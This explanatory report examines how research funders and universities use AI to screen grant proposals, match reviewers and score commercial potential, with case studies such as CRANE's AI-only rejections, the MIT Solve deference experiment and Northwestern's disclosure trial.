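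A weak ranking can still help to remove the worst proposals. Suppose the model's scores and the reviewers' scores both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.26, and a funder removes the 10% of proposals that the model scores lowest. The funder would lose about 3% of the proposals that reviewers would place in their top 5%, compared with 10% if it removed proposals at random. In a programme with 34 awards, it would lose about one winner a year instead of three or four, before any human check.

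An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), found similar results with 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The best result, 0.33, came from Gemma 3 27B when it read only the title and summary, and giving it the full proposal did not help. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns in the text, not evaluating the research. The models also agreed with one another (0.34) more than with the experts, so several funders using different models might still make many of the same mistakes.

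A model can agree with experts and still be wrong. Earlier researchers had used these Swedish applications to show that women needed to be substantially more productive than men to receive the same scores, so a model that matched those scores perfectly would have reproduced the bias.

To avoid relying on experts' scores, Thorne and colleagues planted flaws in six real proposals to UKRI's engineering council and tested whether a model, GPT-OSS-20B, detected them. It usually detected when a proposal no longer fitted the aims of the call, but it missed most problems with clarity. It did best when it read the proposal section by section. Having it play a panel of five reviewers with different personalities took much more computing and worked no better than a single reading. Its comments were mostly valid but concentrated on compliance with the rules.

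None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which are far more capable than the ones funders can run on their own machines. A stronger model could do much better. If each reviewer's score is a shared judgment plus an independent personal error, a correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers implies a correlation of about 0.49 (the square root of 0.24) between each reviewer and the shared judgment. A model that captured that judgment perfectly would therefore reach 0.49 with a single reviewer, while Gemma reached 0.19. However, Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier work in which medium-sized models judged academic texts nearly as well as larger ones such as ChatGPT. Funders that must keep proposals confidential may also be unable to send them to a company's servers.

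### False negatives in an Indian programme

A study in India found that a language model can be a much worse filter than a simple list of keywords. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley et al., 2026) used 959 proposals to a national programme that favoured policy research over technology research. A committee had already chosen 323 of them for peer review, and the researchers tried to reproduce its choices in two ways. One method looked for keywords that people had selected for this call. The other asked a language model whether a proposal's stated objectives fitted the call's themes, and automatically excluded proposals containing certain phrases.

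| | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the committee and kept | 255 | 148 |
| Chosen by the committee but removed (false negatives) | 68 | 175 |
| Rejected by the committee but kept | 115 | 96 |

The language model removed more than half of the proposals that the committee had chosen. This was partly because it was stricter, keeping 244 proposals while the keywords kept 370. A stricter filter should normally keep a better selection, but the committee had chosen only 61% of the proposals that the model kept, compared with 69% of those that the keywords kept.

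Nagarajappa and colleagues did not name the model, and they set it up to exclude cautiously, so the result doesn't show how other models or instructions would perform. It does show that the practicality of human checks depends on how many proposals a filter removes. The model in the Indian study would have removed 715 of 959 proposals, so it would have saved little work if two people had checked each removal. The "la Caixa" models flagged 17% of applications in 2025, few enough for people to check them all.

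### Matching proposals with reviewers

A funder can also use AI without letting it remove proposals. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses it to suggest which panel members should review each proposal. Newman-Griffis and colleagues explain that, like semantic search, the system measures how similar each proposal's title and abstract are to those of each reviewer's past papers. It then assigns proposals to reviewers while balancing workloads and avoiding conflicts of interest, and staff check the assignments.

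The Swiss funder tested the system by comparing its top five reviewers for each proposal with those that people had chosen. With the best method, the overlap was 92% in the life sciences and 88% in mathematics, computing, natural sciences and technology, but only 68% in the social sciences and humanities. The system has less information about researchers in those fields because they publish more books, which databases often leave out, and write more often in languages other than English.

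The "la Caixa" Foundation also uses AI to match proposals with reviewers, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway that do something similar. A bad match does less damage than a wrong rejection, because people still read the proposal and staff can change the reviewer. But it can still affect the score. Thelwall and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers are harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so a proposal sent to a poorly matched reviewer could have an advantage over one sent to a specialist. Matching saves staff time and may make reviewers more willing to take on a review, but it doesn't reduce the number of reviews needed. A funder with 800 applications still needs 2,400 reviews if three experts read each one.

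## CRANE: a British call in which AI rejected applicants without human review

CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers, went further than the "la Caixa" Foundation by letting AI reject proposals that no person had read. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the councils that make up UKRI, funds the network through a five-year grant led by Andrew Martin at the University of Oxford. CRANE spends part of the grant on pilot projects that its members propose. The money came from UKRI, but CRANE wrote the call, recruited the reviewers and made the final decision on the winners.

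### What CRANE told applicants

In June 2026, CRANE (2026) invited proposals on securing systems in which AI agents, robots and people work together. It had about £580,000 to award, enough for 11 projects at the maximum of £50,000 each. Only members could apply, and CRANE planned to recruit reviewers from its members too. A panel from its leadership and advisory board would then rank the proposals.

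CRANE told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the panel would make the final ranking decisions. In slides for an online talk the same month, CRANE (2026) repeated that it might use AI, "subject to institutional limitations". CRANE did not say in either document that AI might reject a proposal by itself. An applicant could reasonably have expected a person to read every proposal, because CRANE also wrote that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria.

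CRANE also asked for research on this kind of problem. Its suggested topics included ways to avoid automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) and to keep meaningful human control when people work with AI.

### The rejections and the reversal

The call closed on 31 July. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before anyone read them. Academics were dismayed and directed some of their criticism at UKRI. Ten days later, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026), CRANE agreed to reassess every application, including those that had passed the AI screen.

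CRANE does not seem to have announced a result since. On 3 December, its *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and named no winners, although it did list the funded projects from a joint summer event. CRANE had planned for the winning projects to start between October and December.

People will now judge the proposals that the AI rejected, so CRANE could count the false negatives, as the "la Caixa" Foundation did in its 2022 trial. The count would be more reliable if the new reviewers did not know which proposals the AI had rejected, because knowing could make them harsher or more generous.

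### The tool, and the case for using it

Neither the call document nor the slides name the AI tool. They also don't state which of the seven criteria it applied, how it scored proposals, whether CRANE had decided in advance to remove half of them, or who approved its use. An EPSRC portfolio manager sits on CRANE's steering group, but neither document records whether the group discussed the AI screening.

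The harm depends heavily on the tool's accuracy. Suppose 60 researchers compete for 12 awards, and an AI removes the 30 proposals it scores lowest. If its scores and the reviewers' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.26, the best average Thelwall and colleagues found, it would remove about four of the reviewers' top 12. Removing 30 proposals at random would remove six of them on average. With a correlation of 0.6, the AI would still remove about two. Thelwall and colleagues suggested using AI scores to find the weakest proposals, a far smaller group than half of the competition.

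CRANE may have wanted a quick first cut because it had allowed six weeks, mostly in August, between the deadline and the results. UKRI, by comparison, is aiming for 90 days on bids that researchers initiate, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). Many of the people best qualified to review the proposals had probably submitted one. The grants were also small, which makes several expert reviews per proposal harder to justify.

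Lack of time is a weaker excuse for having no human check at all. No proposal could exceed 4,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read. If two people had read each of the 30 rejected proposals in the example, as they would at the "la Caixa" Foundation, they would have needed about 20 hours in total. CRANE would still have avoided 90 full reviews, at three per proposal.

### UKRI's eight measures

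UKRI published plans for its own grant assessment on 10 September, two weeks before the CRANE story broke. It had promised in July to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. From October 2026, UKRI is bringing in eight measures:

- limits on applications to some calls that are likely to attract very many, known as demand management
- larger and longer grants for work on government priorities
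- freedom for the staff who run each call to choose how to assess it
- interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards
- more distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals
- a test of triage by UKRI staff, who could reject proposals before expert review
- a trial of scoring that weighs excellence against a call's strategic aims
- exploration of AI-assisted assessment

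Only the last measure uses AI to assess proposals. UKRI will start with a retrospective trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. Nobody loses a grant in such a trial, and it can reveal disagreements in both directions, including funded proposals that the AI would have rejected. But it measures only how closely the AI agrees with earlier panels.

Outside researchers are running similar tests. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that UKRI is opening up data on as many as 2,000 proposals for such tests. An Open University team is testing four roles for AI on past applications, including the triage of weak proposals, according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. Team member Petr Knoth argues that AI has a lower standard to beat than it might seem, because tired reviewers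 often produce results that resemble a lottery.

Triage by staff could produce the same blind spot as CRANE's screen, unless UKRI sends some of the rejects to reviewers anyway. Demand management can hide rejections from the funder altogether, because universities must choose which of their researchers may apply. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites a warning, from a review commissioned by UKRI, that universities may have less experience of selecting proposals and may choose badly. Salmon also points out that tighter finances, as well as AI-written applications, have made competition fiercer.

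Distributed peer review deals with the shortage of reviewers more directly. If every applicant has to review eight other proposals, each proposal gets eight reviews, however many people apply. UKRI (2026) expects the method to shorten the process and remove the need for external panels. But applicants would be judging their rivals, and busy ones might give the work to a chatbot.

Academic Jobs, a careers website, reports that British funders still bar reviewers from using generative AI to assess proposals. If that is right, a UKRI reviewer could not have used AI as CRANE did to reject half of its applications without human review. It is unclear whether the bar also applies to a network like CRANE that distributes UKRI's money.

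### The European Research Council's guidelines

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of researcher-led science, takes a stricter position. Its guidelines for reviewers, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026), are based on two principles. Under non-delegation, reviewers may not ask an AI system to understand or evaluate a proposal, and under confidentiality, they may not send any part of it to an outside AI system.

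| What the reviewer wants to do | Allowed? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a proposal to ChatGPT | No | Confidentiality |
| Get a summary from a model on their own computer, to save time | No | Non-delegation |
| Have AI draft a review and then edit it | No | Non-delegation |
| Ask AI whether their review has missed anything important | No | Non-delegation |
| Have AI turn their bullet points into paragraphs | Yes | The tool is secure and adds no new judgments |
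| Polish or translate a finished review | Yes | The tool receives no personal data or proposal text |
| Search for background on the topic | Yes | The reviewer checks the results |

A reviewer may use a university's internal AI system if contracts protect the data, but the rule against delegation still bars asking it to assess the proposal. The ERC even prohibits having AI draft a review that the reviewer then rewrites, because deciding what belongs in a review is part of judging the proposal. These rules are hard to enforce because the ERC cannot see what reviewers do on their own computers.

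The guidelines are for panel members and remote reviewers, so they don't directly address screening by the funder. But such screening would be hard to reconcile with non-delegation. The "la Caixa" Foundation's models evaluate every proposal, and most proposals go forward without anyone checking the models' assessments at that stage.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These are listed in an annex and include filtering job applications, deciding university admissions and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Evaluating research proposals is not on the list. A European funder that uses AI to evaluate proposals therefore generally has no duty under the Act to have a person oversee the system, tell applicants about it or explain a rejection. However, an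 AI system that selects people for a fellowship that is also a job, or for a funded doctoral place, could count as recruitment or university admission.

In the EU, the data protection rule that led the "la Caixa" Foundation to treat its flags as recommendations is a bigger obstacle than the AI Act to rejecting applicants as CRANE did. Neither would normally cover a British network that funds British universities. Britain's data protection rule has been looser since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In most cases, an organisation may let software alone make a significant decision about someone if it informs the person and lets them contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Lawyers could argue over whether refusing someone a £50,000 grant is a significant decision, particularly as the money goes to the applicant's university.

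### Forbidding AI triage or checking it

The best argument for the ERC's rule is that reviewers who start from an AI's assessment don't form an independent view, so their judgment loses much of its value. If they all use the same few models, this algorithmic monoculture may leave three reviews of a proposal with little more than one opinion between them.

AI-written applications make this worse. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, told Times Higher Education (*New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*) that AI agents can write and submit a bid unaided, so the cost of producing one falls to zero. He warned that if agents also did the reviewing, the scores would measure only how closely a bid imitated what funders had rewarded before.

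Yet in the analysis of 12 funders that Times Higher Education covered, Rees and James Wilsdon, who runs the Research on Research Institute, argued that AI could help to prioritise and shortlist applications. The case for using AI this way, with people checking the rejections, is that funders can no longer have experts read every proposal carefully. A funder that bans AI while applications grow by half has to limit who may apply, hurry its reviewers or let staff reject more proposals, and each of these options loses good proposals too. The human checks need not be a formality, since the "la Caixa" Foundation's checkers have overturned at least a quarter of the AI's flags.

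Human reviewers could still narrow the range of funded research if AI were kept out. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two proposals to study AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers and no existing dataset, and the other a widely used English-language system with data and early results. A panel could fairly call the English project more feasible. If panels keep doing so, the lack of past research on the small language will keep it poorly studied. Deliverability was one of CRANE's criteria, so a person or an AI applying them could have made the same choice.

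The two approaches differ most over whether people who check an AI's rejections are judging the proposals on their merits. A funder could test this by mixing some unflagged proposals in with the flagged ones and removing the labels. If the checkers then rejected flagged proposals much less often than when they could see the flags, they had been deferring to the AI.

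## MIT Solve: how far human screeners follow an AI recommendation

Nobody knows how the "la Caixa" checkers would have judged the flagged proposals without seeing the flags. An experiment at MIT Solve could measure the average influence of an AI's recommendation because it showed the recommendation to randomly chosen screeners. MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology that addresses social problems. Winners receive $10,000, nine months of support and access to further funding. Over 2,200 people or teams applied in 2024. Staff normally reject about half of the entries before outside judges score the rest, and the experiment studied that initial screening.

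### Forty-eight entries and 228 screeners

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, randomly chose 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 challenge on fair access to health care. MIT Solve's staff ask five questions about each entry, and a single "no" is enough to reject it:

- Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
- Is there at least a prototype?
- Does it address the challenge question?
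- Does it rely on technology?
- Is it good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time?

Staff regard the questions about completeness and overall quality as subjective, and the other three as objective.

The researchers gave GPT-4 examples of entries that staff had passed and failed the year before. For each question, it wrote about 200 words of reasons and estimated the chance that the entry passed. The researchers required at least 75% on every question because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the entries, though they call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. At that threshold, the AI recommended passing 20 of the 48 entries (42%).

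The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve's own staff, judges and affiliates) and 156 novices, mostly business undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons. They also drew the entries at random. A 2.5-minute countdown ran for each entry. About 63 people screened each one, roughly 21 per condition, making 3,002 decisions. Everyone could also open an AI-written summary of the entry, so some AI help was available even without a recommendation.

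### How far the screeners moved

Without a recommendation, screeners passed 68% of entries. They passed 62% when they saw the AI's recommendation and 57% when they also saw its reasons. The table shows how often screeners made the decision the AI recommended, including those in the control group, who could not see the recommendation.

| AI's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
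|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, on objective questions | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail, on subjective questions | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The control group's column matters because screeners often agree with the AI without seeing its recommendation. Screeners who saw the recommendation made the same decision as the AI 75% of the time, compared with 54% for similar screeners who didn't see it, so the recommendation accounts for 21 percentage points of the agreement.

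The bottom row combines two kinds of rejection. Reasons added nothing when the AI failed an entry on objective questions, but they added almost 12 points when it failed one on subjective questions. Screeners seem to have trusted the AI on facts without needing reasons, and on opinions mainly when it gave them. Even with reasons, they deferred less on subjective questions than on objective ones. Without AI, 76% would have passed the entries that it failed on subjective questions. The recommendation alone changed the minds of about a quarter of those people, and adding reasons raised that to about two-fifths. On objective questions, around half of the screeners who would have disagreed with the AI changed their minds, with or without reasons. These are net figures, which assume that nobody moved away from the AI.

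Rejections rose partly because of the 75% threshold. The AI was stricter than the screeners, so those who followed it rejected more entries. With a lower threshold, screeners who followed the AI just as often might have passed more entries. MIT Solve had too little capacity to pass 68% of entries, so a stricter screen was not a mistake in itself.

When the AI recommended failing an entry, screeners passed it 40% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 35% if they also saw the reasons. In the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2025 round, people reinstated a similar share of flagged proposals, 38% (46 of 122). But MIT Solve's screeners would have passed 62% of the same entries without AI, so people can overrule an AI more than a third of the time and still be strongly influenced by it.

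By influencing individual screeners, an AI recommendation also weakens the check that a second screener provides. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry separately, and they discuss it only if they disagree. Suppose the AI fails an entry on subjective questions and the two screeners decide independently. Without AI, both would reject the entry, with no discussion, about 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If both saw the recommendation and its reasons, that would rise to about 31% (0.56 × 0.56).

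### Experts and novices

Experts followed the AI about as much as novices did, except that a recommendation to pass an entry mainly influenced novices when it came with reasons. MIT Solve's own account differs slightly. In *The Future of Grant-Making*, Wagh and Hanna write that experienced reviewers used the AI more selectively, while less experienced ones became more consistent. Both accounts could be true, because reviewers can use the AI more selectively without using it less on average.

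The experiment counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, so its experts knew the competition but not necessarily medicine. It can't show whether a doctor would defer to the AI as readily on a claim about a medical device.

However, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports an experiment in which non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Clinicians can compare the AI's answer with the picture of the skin, but it is much harder to check whether an idea deserves a reviewer's time, especially in 2.5 minutes.

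### When following the AI is justified

Deference means following a score or recommendation where your own judgment would have differed. It isn't always a mistake, because deferring improves a screener's decisions if the AI is right more often than the screener in the cases where they disagree.

Suppose a screener and an AI disagree about 40 entries, and the AI is right about 24 of them. A screener who always follows the AI corrects 24 mistakes and makes 16 new ones, a net gain of 8. A second screener follows it on 20 entries chosen at random, which on average corrects 12 mistakes and adds 8, a net gain of 4. A third checks the entries first and also follows the AI on 20, of which the AI is right about 18 and wrong about 2, a net gain of 16. The second and third screeners follow the AI equally often, so we can't tell them apart by counting how often people follow it.

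To separate justified reliance from blind deference, researchers need each screener's decision before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and a judgment of the entry by people who never saw the AI's output. They could also plant recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the screeners catch. The MIT Solve experiment used a control group instead of recording each screener's initial decision. This design can estimate the average effect, but it can't identify which screeners changed their minds or whether they were right to.

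The experiment also had outside judgments of quality, but successive versions of the paper draw different conclusions from them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better entries than the control group or the group that also saw reasons. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both AI groups did better than the control group and that reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, says the newest version finds that the recommendation alone improved decisions and that adding reasons did not.

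All three versions report that adding reasons to the AI's recommendation made people follow it more but did not improve their decisions. It remains unsettled whether a recommendation with reasons leads to better decisions than no AI at all.

Wright also reports that showing screeners the AI's reasons substantially increased false negatives, as judged by independent experts. The researchers think people read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology consultancy's summary, there were four experts. The AI recommended failing only 28 entries, so the finding about false negatives depends on four people's judgments of a small number of entries.

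In mouse-click data from three of the four sessions, screeners who clicked around an application more were more likely to overrule the AI when it failed the entry on objective questions and gave reasons. This fits the idea that checking an application affects whether screeners follow the AI. But the researchers did not assign anyone to click more, so screeners who already disagreed may have been looking for evidence to support their view.

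### What MIT Solve's own tool got wrong

MIT Solve later used an AI tool in its 2025 competitions to pass some entries, fail others and send the uncertain ones to staff. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the year's workload was over 2,900 applications and 190 hours of manual review, or about four minutes per application, and that the tool halved the screening time.

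Staff then audited 80 of the tool's decisions and agreed with 70, according to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool passed an entry that people would have failed, which takes reviewers some time but loses no good ideas. In the other two, it failed an entry that people passed. On a second look, staff sided with the tool on one and thought the other would not have reached the semi-finals anyway. The audit is reassuring about false negatives, but MIT Solve does not say how many of the 80 decisions were rejections. Auditors who knew the tool's decision may also have leaned toward it.

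The AI's reasons were worse than its decisions. When people and the AI both rejected an entry, people thought at least one of the AI's stated reasons was wrong 53% of the time. The most common mistakes were about how well an idea fitted the challenge and how it used technology, two questions that MIT Solve's staff had classed as objective. Wagh and Hanna had described AI as most reliable on basic eligibility and fit with a funder's priorities. The two questions may not be fully objective, since deciding whether an idea addresses a challenge takes some judgment.

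A false reason for a correct recommendation would also mislead careful screeners. Some would check the reason, find it false and wrongly overrule the AI.

### Stanford Impact Labs: people first, then the AI

After the MIT Solve experiment, several participating staff suggested letting screeners form an opinion before they saw the AI's. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, did roughly that. Each year, academics, practitioners and staff cut the over 70 short proposals it receives to about 15, which subject experts then read.

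Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which several AI agents research each proposal and another compares proposals in pairs, deciding which is stronger and why. It ran over a thousand comparisons among 70 proposals, or nearly 30 of a possible 69 for each proposal. The system then ranked the proposals with Elo ratings, as used in chess, where beating a highly rated opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. The exercise took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

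The organisation first tested the system on more than 200 applications from the previous four years. The AI was as good as the human reviewers at picking out the proposals that eventually won funding, though its shortlists differed slightly.

This test favoured the human reviewers, because only proposals on their shortlist could win funding. If the AI chose a good proposal that they had missed, the choice counted against it. This selective labels problem, which also came up earlier, makes the AI's equal score more impressive. But the agents also carried out literature reviews, and if these turned up work that a past grant had paid for, the AI would have had a clue about who won.

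In the 2025–26 round, staff ran their normal process, then showed the AI's reports to key decision-makers before they settled the final shortlist. The reports matched many of the existing assessments. They mattered most for borderline proposals, where they included points that the human reviewers had not raised. Later, staff also used the reports to find suitable expert reviewers and prepare interview questions. Stanford Impact Labs does not say how many shortlisting decisions changed or whether the changes were improvements.

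Because people judged the proposals first, there was a record of their views for anyone to compare with the final choice. But the test had no control group, and a few people discussing borderline cases may change their minds without any new report. Early analysis suggested that using the AI could affect some fields or methods more than others. The organisation has not been able to tell whether that would be bias or better judgment, and people still review every proposal. (A venture capital partner who sees only the top-scored start-ups has no such chance to disagree about the rest.)

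### Experiments that complicate the result

Other recent experiments do not support a general rule that written explanations make people worse at catching errors. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People caught an AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it gave a fluent explanation, compared with 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In the first version of their paper, the researchers called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper, reporting that the differences between the four kinds of help tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no one kind works best for every task.

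Explanations can even make people less likely to follow an AI's recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made lending decisions using an AI's predictions of who would default. When the explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, although its recommendation would have made the most profit. GPT-4's reasons at MIT Solve supported its recommendation, whereas these explanations revealed something participants objected to.

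When participants' bonuses depended on the loans being repaid, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations were purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographic details, which suggests that people were avoiding information that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. A funder therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will want to read the explanations it gives them.

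## Commercial-potential scores for university research

Funders and competitions screen ideas that people send them, but many university scientists never tell anyone that a finding might be useful to a company. Several research groups have built AI systems that go through published papers, estimate which ones firms will use, and point university staff or companies to them.

### Why few findings reach firms

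A university's technology transfer office patents and licenses its researchers' inventions. The work usually starts when a scientist files an invention disclosure, a report describing something that might be worth protecting. Staff decide whether to pay for a patent, then look for a company to license the invention or help the scientist found a start-up. The Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 US law, requires universities to share licensing income with inventors. Even so, scientists disclose so few inventions that disclosure is often the bottleneck, according to Carter-Johnson (2014) in *Beyond Einstein and Edison*.

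Masclans, Hasan and Cohen (2023), in *The commercial potential of science and its realization*, describe obstacles to commercialization for both academics and firms. Most academics are not working for profit, and explaining a finding to companies takes effort that universities may not reward. Firms can't read all the research, so they look at famous universities, researchers they already know and nearby laboratories. Siegel, in *Prize Lecture*, reports similar obstacles from interviews with 100 people involved in technology transfer at five American universities. The interviewees described information and cultural barriers between universities and firms, and too little reward for academics who take part.

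Offices are also short of time and money. Northwestern University's office receives about 300 disclosures a year, according to *Dragos Visan* (2026), and evaluating them takes skilled staff a long time. WARF, the foundation that commercializes research from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, chooses 10 to 15 projects a year for its accelerator out of hundreds of disclosures. An AI score could therefore help an office find inventions that nobody has disclosed or choose among those it already has, though the evidence is much better for the first use.

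### How the score works

The same three researchers developed the best-documented score in *Measuring the Commercial Potential of Science* (2024), which the *Strategic Management Journal* published in 2025. They wanted to estimate whether a firm would expect to profit from a finding. Nobody records such expectations, so as a substitute they trained the score to predict whether a paper was cited by a patent that the owner later renewed. Owners of US patents must pay a fee about every four years to keep them in force, and paying it suggests that they still expect the invention to be worth something.

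The score is based only on the paper's abstract, not on its authors, university or journal. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific articles, turns the abstract into numbers, and a neural network turns those into a score between 0 and 1.

Masclans and colleagues trained a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2020, using only information from before that year. The 2020 model, for example, learned from papers published between 2006 and 2015 and from patent records up to 2019. The researchers left out papers from 2016 to 2019 because no patent citing them could have come up for renewal yet. For each model, they drew 10,000 papers that renewed patents had cited and 10,000 that no renewed patent had cited. They used 75% of these papers for training, 12.5% for adjusting the model, and the remaining 12.5% for testing.

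The model was trained on equal numbers of papers that renewed patents did and did not cite, but in the full data, renewed patents cite only about 5% of papers. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the abstract gives no reason to expect a higher or lower chance than the average, which is about 5%, not 50%. The score is more useful for ranking papers than for predicting what will happen to any one of them.

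On the held-out papers, the yearly models had an average AUROC of 0.82, ranging from 0.80 to 0.84. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen cited paper scores higher than a randomly chosen uncited one, and guessing would give 0.5.

Even at that accuracy, the model produces many false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.5, the 2020 model flagged 79% of the cited papers and 29% of the others. Among 10,000 ordinary papers, of which 500 will be cited, it would flag about 390 of the 500 and about 2,770 of the other 9,500, so only about one flagged paper in eight would be cited.

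A larger test gave similar results. The researchers scored 5.2 million papers from 126 American universities, each with a model trained on earlier years. Renewed patents cited 15.6% of the papers in the top-scoring quarter and 0.7% of those in the bottom quarter. The score also predicted these citations slightly better than six measures of author, university and journal fame combined.

Authors could try to raise their scores by making their abstracts sound more commercial. To test this, Masclans and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite 50,000 abstracts in that style, and the scoring model's classifications did not change significantly. This suggests that the scores depend on the science, though an author who could check the score after each edit might do better than ChatGPT did in one attempt.

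### What the score predicted at one university

Because a patent citation doesn't show that an invention was sold, the researchers also tested the score on outcomes it had not been trained on. They collected 96,564 articles published between 2000 and 2020 from one major research university, along with its technology transfer office's records. They linked 13,445 of these articles to disclosed inventions by matching authors, dates and titles. The table shows how much more likely each outcome was when an article's score was one standard deviation (0.31) higher.

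| Outcome for the linked invention | Increase in percentage points | Increase relative to the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist disclosed it | 6.9 | 44% |
| The office invested in it | 5.6 | 51% |
| The office sought a patent | 4.5 | 49% |
| A firm signed an agreement | 4.2 | 43% |
| A firm took a licence | 1.8 | 36% |
| It earned revenue | 0.7 | 41% |

The office made its decisions without the score, so its staff were not deferring to it. They and the model reached similar judgments separately.

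The score mainly predicts the first step, whether an article leads to a disclosure. Among disclosed inventions, a score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of investment only from 50% to 54%. Among the roughly 1,300 inventions the office had invested in, the score did not predict licences, start-ups, venture capital or revenue.

Masclans and colleagues think this happened because the office's staff had already considered commercial potential. That is plausible, since the inventions they chose would be more alike than the rest. But the score may also be better at identifying inventions that look patentable than inventions that sell. Either way, an office would gain little from using it to choose between inventions it already backs.

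The score could matter for undisclosed research. Even among articles in the top quarter of scores, only about 25% led to a disclosure. In their 2023 draft, the researchers called the lack of disclosure the main barrier to commercialization, whether scientists chose not to disclose or the office didn't know about the work. Company patents were 58% less likely to cite a high-scoring article if nobody had disclosed it.

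Some of that gap must come from scientists disclosing the work that firms already want. Firms can also use a published finding without the office, and more high-scoring articles reached company patents that way than through the office. More disclosures would therefore bring the university more inventions to license, but some of the science would have reached industry anyway.

### Scientifiq.ai

The researchers put the scores of English-language articles published since 2000 on a public website, Scientifiq.ai. Fuqua School of Business' *Can AI Predict the Commercial Value of the Next Scientific Breakthrough?* gives the example of a firm that has developed a molecule but can't get it into the body. The firm could search the site for scientists working on drug delivery instead of telephoning one university after another. Sharique Hasan, one of the developers, calls the site "a matching tool".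 The school also expects technology transfer offices to use it on their own researchers' papers, and funding agencies to use it to estimate the economic impact of their grants.

Wide use of the scores could start a feedback loop. If firms use them to find papers and then cite those papers in patents, the papers become examples of commercial science for training later models. A paper would usually take seven or eight years to become a training example, because its first citation in a renewed patent comes 3.5 years after publication on average and the renewal takes another four. That delay would make the effect hard to notice.

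The training labels have a flaw even without the loop. If no firm ever came across a paper, the model is trained to treat that paper as having no commercial potential, although a firm might have used it. Masclans and colleagues acknowledge that when a high-scoring paper goes uncited, they can't tell whether the model was wrong or firms missed an opportunity.

### Northwestern's trial

Commercial-potential scores have an effect only if someone acts on them. At Northwestern University, a group led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones tried to find scientists whose work companies were already using. *AI tools can help universities maximize research impacts*, Wang's 2024 article in *Nature*, describes a biologist with hundreds of papers and tens of millions of dollars in grants. Many companies' patents cited her work, but she didn't know this and had never contacted the technology transfer office.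 Within a week of talking with the office's former head, she filed her first disclosure.

The group's platform, InnovationInsights, does this search systematically. According to the Northwestern Innovation Institute, which built it, staff can look up each researcher's publications, disclosures and citations in company patents. The platform also gives every paper a commercial-potential score from models trained on decades of records linking research to later outcomes.

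The institute then ran a preregistered randomized experiment. It began with nearly 150 tenured and tenure-track faculty members who had high-scoring research but no recent contact with the office. Staff wrote to a randomly chosen group about their own promising papers, and more than 70% replied. Within months, that group was disclosing new inventions at more than twice the rate of the control group.

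Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that such a system can change what scientists do. However, the institute doesn't give the number of disclosures, which could be small because people with no recent contact with the office probably disclose very little. If 75 people who were contacted made 9 disclosures and 75 controls made 4, the rate would have more than doubled, but chance alone would favour the contacted group by that much about one time in eight. With 45 disclosures against 20, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

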